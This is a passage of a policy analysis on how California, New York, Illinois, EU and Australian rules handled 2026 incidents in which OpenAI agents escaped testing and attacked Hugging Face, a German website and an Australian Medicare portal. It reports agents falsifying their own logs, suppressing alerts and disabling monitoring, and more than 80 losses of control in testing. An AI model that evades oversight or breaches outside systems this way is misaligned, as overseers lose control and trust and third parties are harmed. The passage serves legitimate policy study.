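The fourth is more arguable. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law's wording excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking. Agents that falsify their own logs are plausibly deceiving their developer. Reasonable people could still differ on whether the episode showed a materially greater risk of a disaster on the scale of 50 deaths.

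Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He said this before METR published its evidence of falsified logs later that month. The office has since told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

Another episode fits the fourth definition better. In October, OpenAI reported that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring during ordinary internal use, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Whether OpenAI filed a report with the state is not public, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law.

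The same secrecy makes it hard to judge the law's effect on reporting more generally. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the page with the reporting portal, gives no count of reports. Cal OES must publish anonymised totals every year from 1 January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." OpenAI had noticed irregular activity by its agents as early as May, but outsiders can't tell whether its quarterly summaries to the state mentioned this, and so whether SB 53 revealed it to officials.

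New York's RAISE Act copied the definition of a critical incident. The act sets a shorter reporting deadline, but even if it had been in force in July, OpenAI probably would not have had to report. Critics of early rules predict this sort of copying. New York's amendments date from March 2026, four months before the problem became apparent. Illinois modelled its frontier law on both states' acts, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and its governor signed it in early July, about two weeks before OpenAI's disclosure.

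### Would the vetoed law have caught it?

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, that would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that it would have let the state start working on mandatory audits earlier.

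Newsom argued in his veto message that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The 2026 break-outs do not support this, since they came from some of the industry's biggest developers. But it is less certain that audits would have stopped them. In 2025, auditors had no agreed method for testing whether a sandbox could contain agents able to find unknown flaws, and New York City's hiring audits show that a loosely scoped legal duty can achieve little. The stronger argument for audits is that an auditor with a legal right of access might have asked about the irregular activity in May.

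METR and Redwood Research had no such right. OpenAI limited their investigation to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. This voluntary testing produced the best public account of what the agents did, but it revealed little about what OpenAI's managers knew.

### Europe's exemption for research

The AI Act's reporting duty is broader than California's in one way, because the Commission's guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face attack probably qualifies. Europeans disagree about whether the Act applies to what a company does inside its own laboratory.

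The Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing models when the agents escaped, and some of these models had not been released, so the Act arguably did not yet apply to them. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers were disputing whether the Act covered the incidents.

There are also good arguments against applying the exemption for development. The Act requires providers of the most powerful models to reduce systemic risks that may come from their "development" as well as their sale and use, and this requirement would mean little if development were always exempt. The exemption would be a weaker defence for any model already on sale, and it does not cover tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI could truthfully reply that it never meant to test its models in the real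 world and that the agents got there by accident, but that would be an awkward defence.

The Commission has acted as though the Act applies. In October, its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information on security, outside evaluation and monitoring, after judging that the documents they had voluntarily disclosed were not enough, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Euronews report. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

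The Commission gained its power to fine these companies only weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, so the AI Act did not prevent the break-ins or reveal them first. It does let officials demand answers, which a voluntary code would not, and the investigations may establish whether the Act covers laboratories. If a court decides that it does not, only a new law could extend it to them.

### The laws behind California's lawsuit

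California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after opening an investigation in September and serving a subpoena on the 30th. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a public nuisance provision of the civil code that California adopted in 1872. The caption does not cite SB 53.

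Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, ignored signs that its agents had already escaped, and broke its own internal policies. Each of these resembles something SB 53 prohibits, since it bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and failure to follow a published framework. SB 53 provides for a civil penalty, but under the other two laws Bonta can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices. The complaint also seeks any profits from the alleged violations.

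The older law allows a smaller fine per violation than SB 53. Each defendant can be fined $2,500 for each proven violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta would have to prove 400 violations by a single defendant to match SB 53's maximum fine for one.

During Bonta's investigation, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta accuses the company of obstruction, alleging that it answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published. The court has not yet ruled on any of these claims.

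The suit supports Dickinson's preference for general law in one respect. A plaintiff could argue that a nineteenth-century nuisance provision covers a swarm of AI agents, while a 2025 definition written for frontier AI did not clearly cover one. However, the suit came four months after the attack, and a judge may take years to rule. General law also gave officials no reason to ask questions until Hugging Face announced the hack.

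The notice to Australia was even later. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a portal holding data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Developers report to a Californian office under SB 53 and to European ones under the AI Act. Neither law requires them to warn a foreign government whose systems their agent has entered.

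| Event | How it became known | What the AI-specific rules did |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent hijacks a German website, May | A Reuters report in September | SB 53 did not cover it |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal, June | The government learned in September | Required no notice to Australia |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face detected and announced it | Not reportable in California, according to the state; the EU asked questions in October |
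| Agents disable monitoring inside OpenAI | OpenAI reported it in October | Possibly reportable in California, but any report is confidential |
| More than 80 losses of control in OpenAI's tests | OpenAI's admission to the attorney general | None known; the admission came in an investigation that led to a suit under older laws |

### Repairing the rules after the summer

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and backed SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. On 21 August it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaching another organisation's security and exposing its confidential information. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure 18 days earlier. The change OpenAI requested would close much of the gap in the law that its own agents had exposed.

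The International Center for Law & Economics and other critics would expect a large company to favour rules that burden its rivals, and some commentators read the request cynically. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider noted that the request lets OpenAI advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and take credit for slowing them down. A Google DeepMind employee gave a more practical reason for binding rules, asking whether xAI would ever slow down voluntarily. A company that pauses alone falls behind those that don't, which is also the most likely reason the promises to pause did not last.

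OpenAI made its request near the end of California's legislative session. On 9 September Newsom signed two other laws, one setting criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems and the other creating a register of AI auditors by 2029. *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was building its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. This is the standard argument against early rules, applied here to testing infrastructure. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

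Illinois has gone further on outside scrutiny. Its law is the first in the country to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Investigators would then no longer need a company's consent to look inside. But the auditors will check compliance with the state's law, which does not mention sandboxes, so the audits may not cover them.

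New York could correct its incident rules fastest. The RAISE Act lets the Department of Financial Services write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, so the department could require developers to report break-outs like the one at Hugging Face without new legislation. The act does not require the department to do this.
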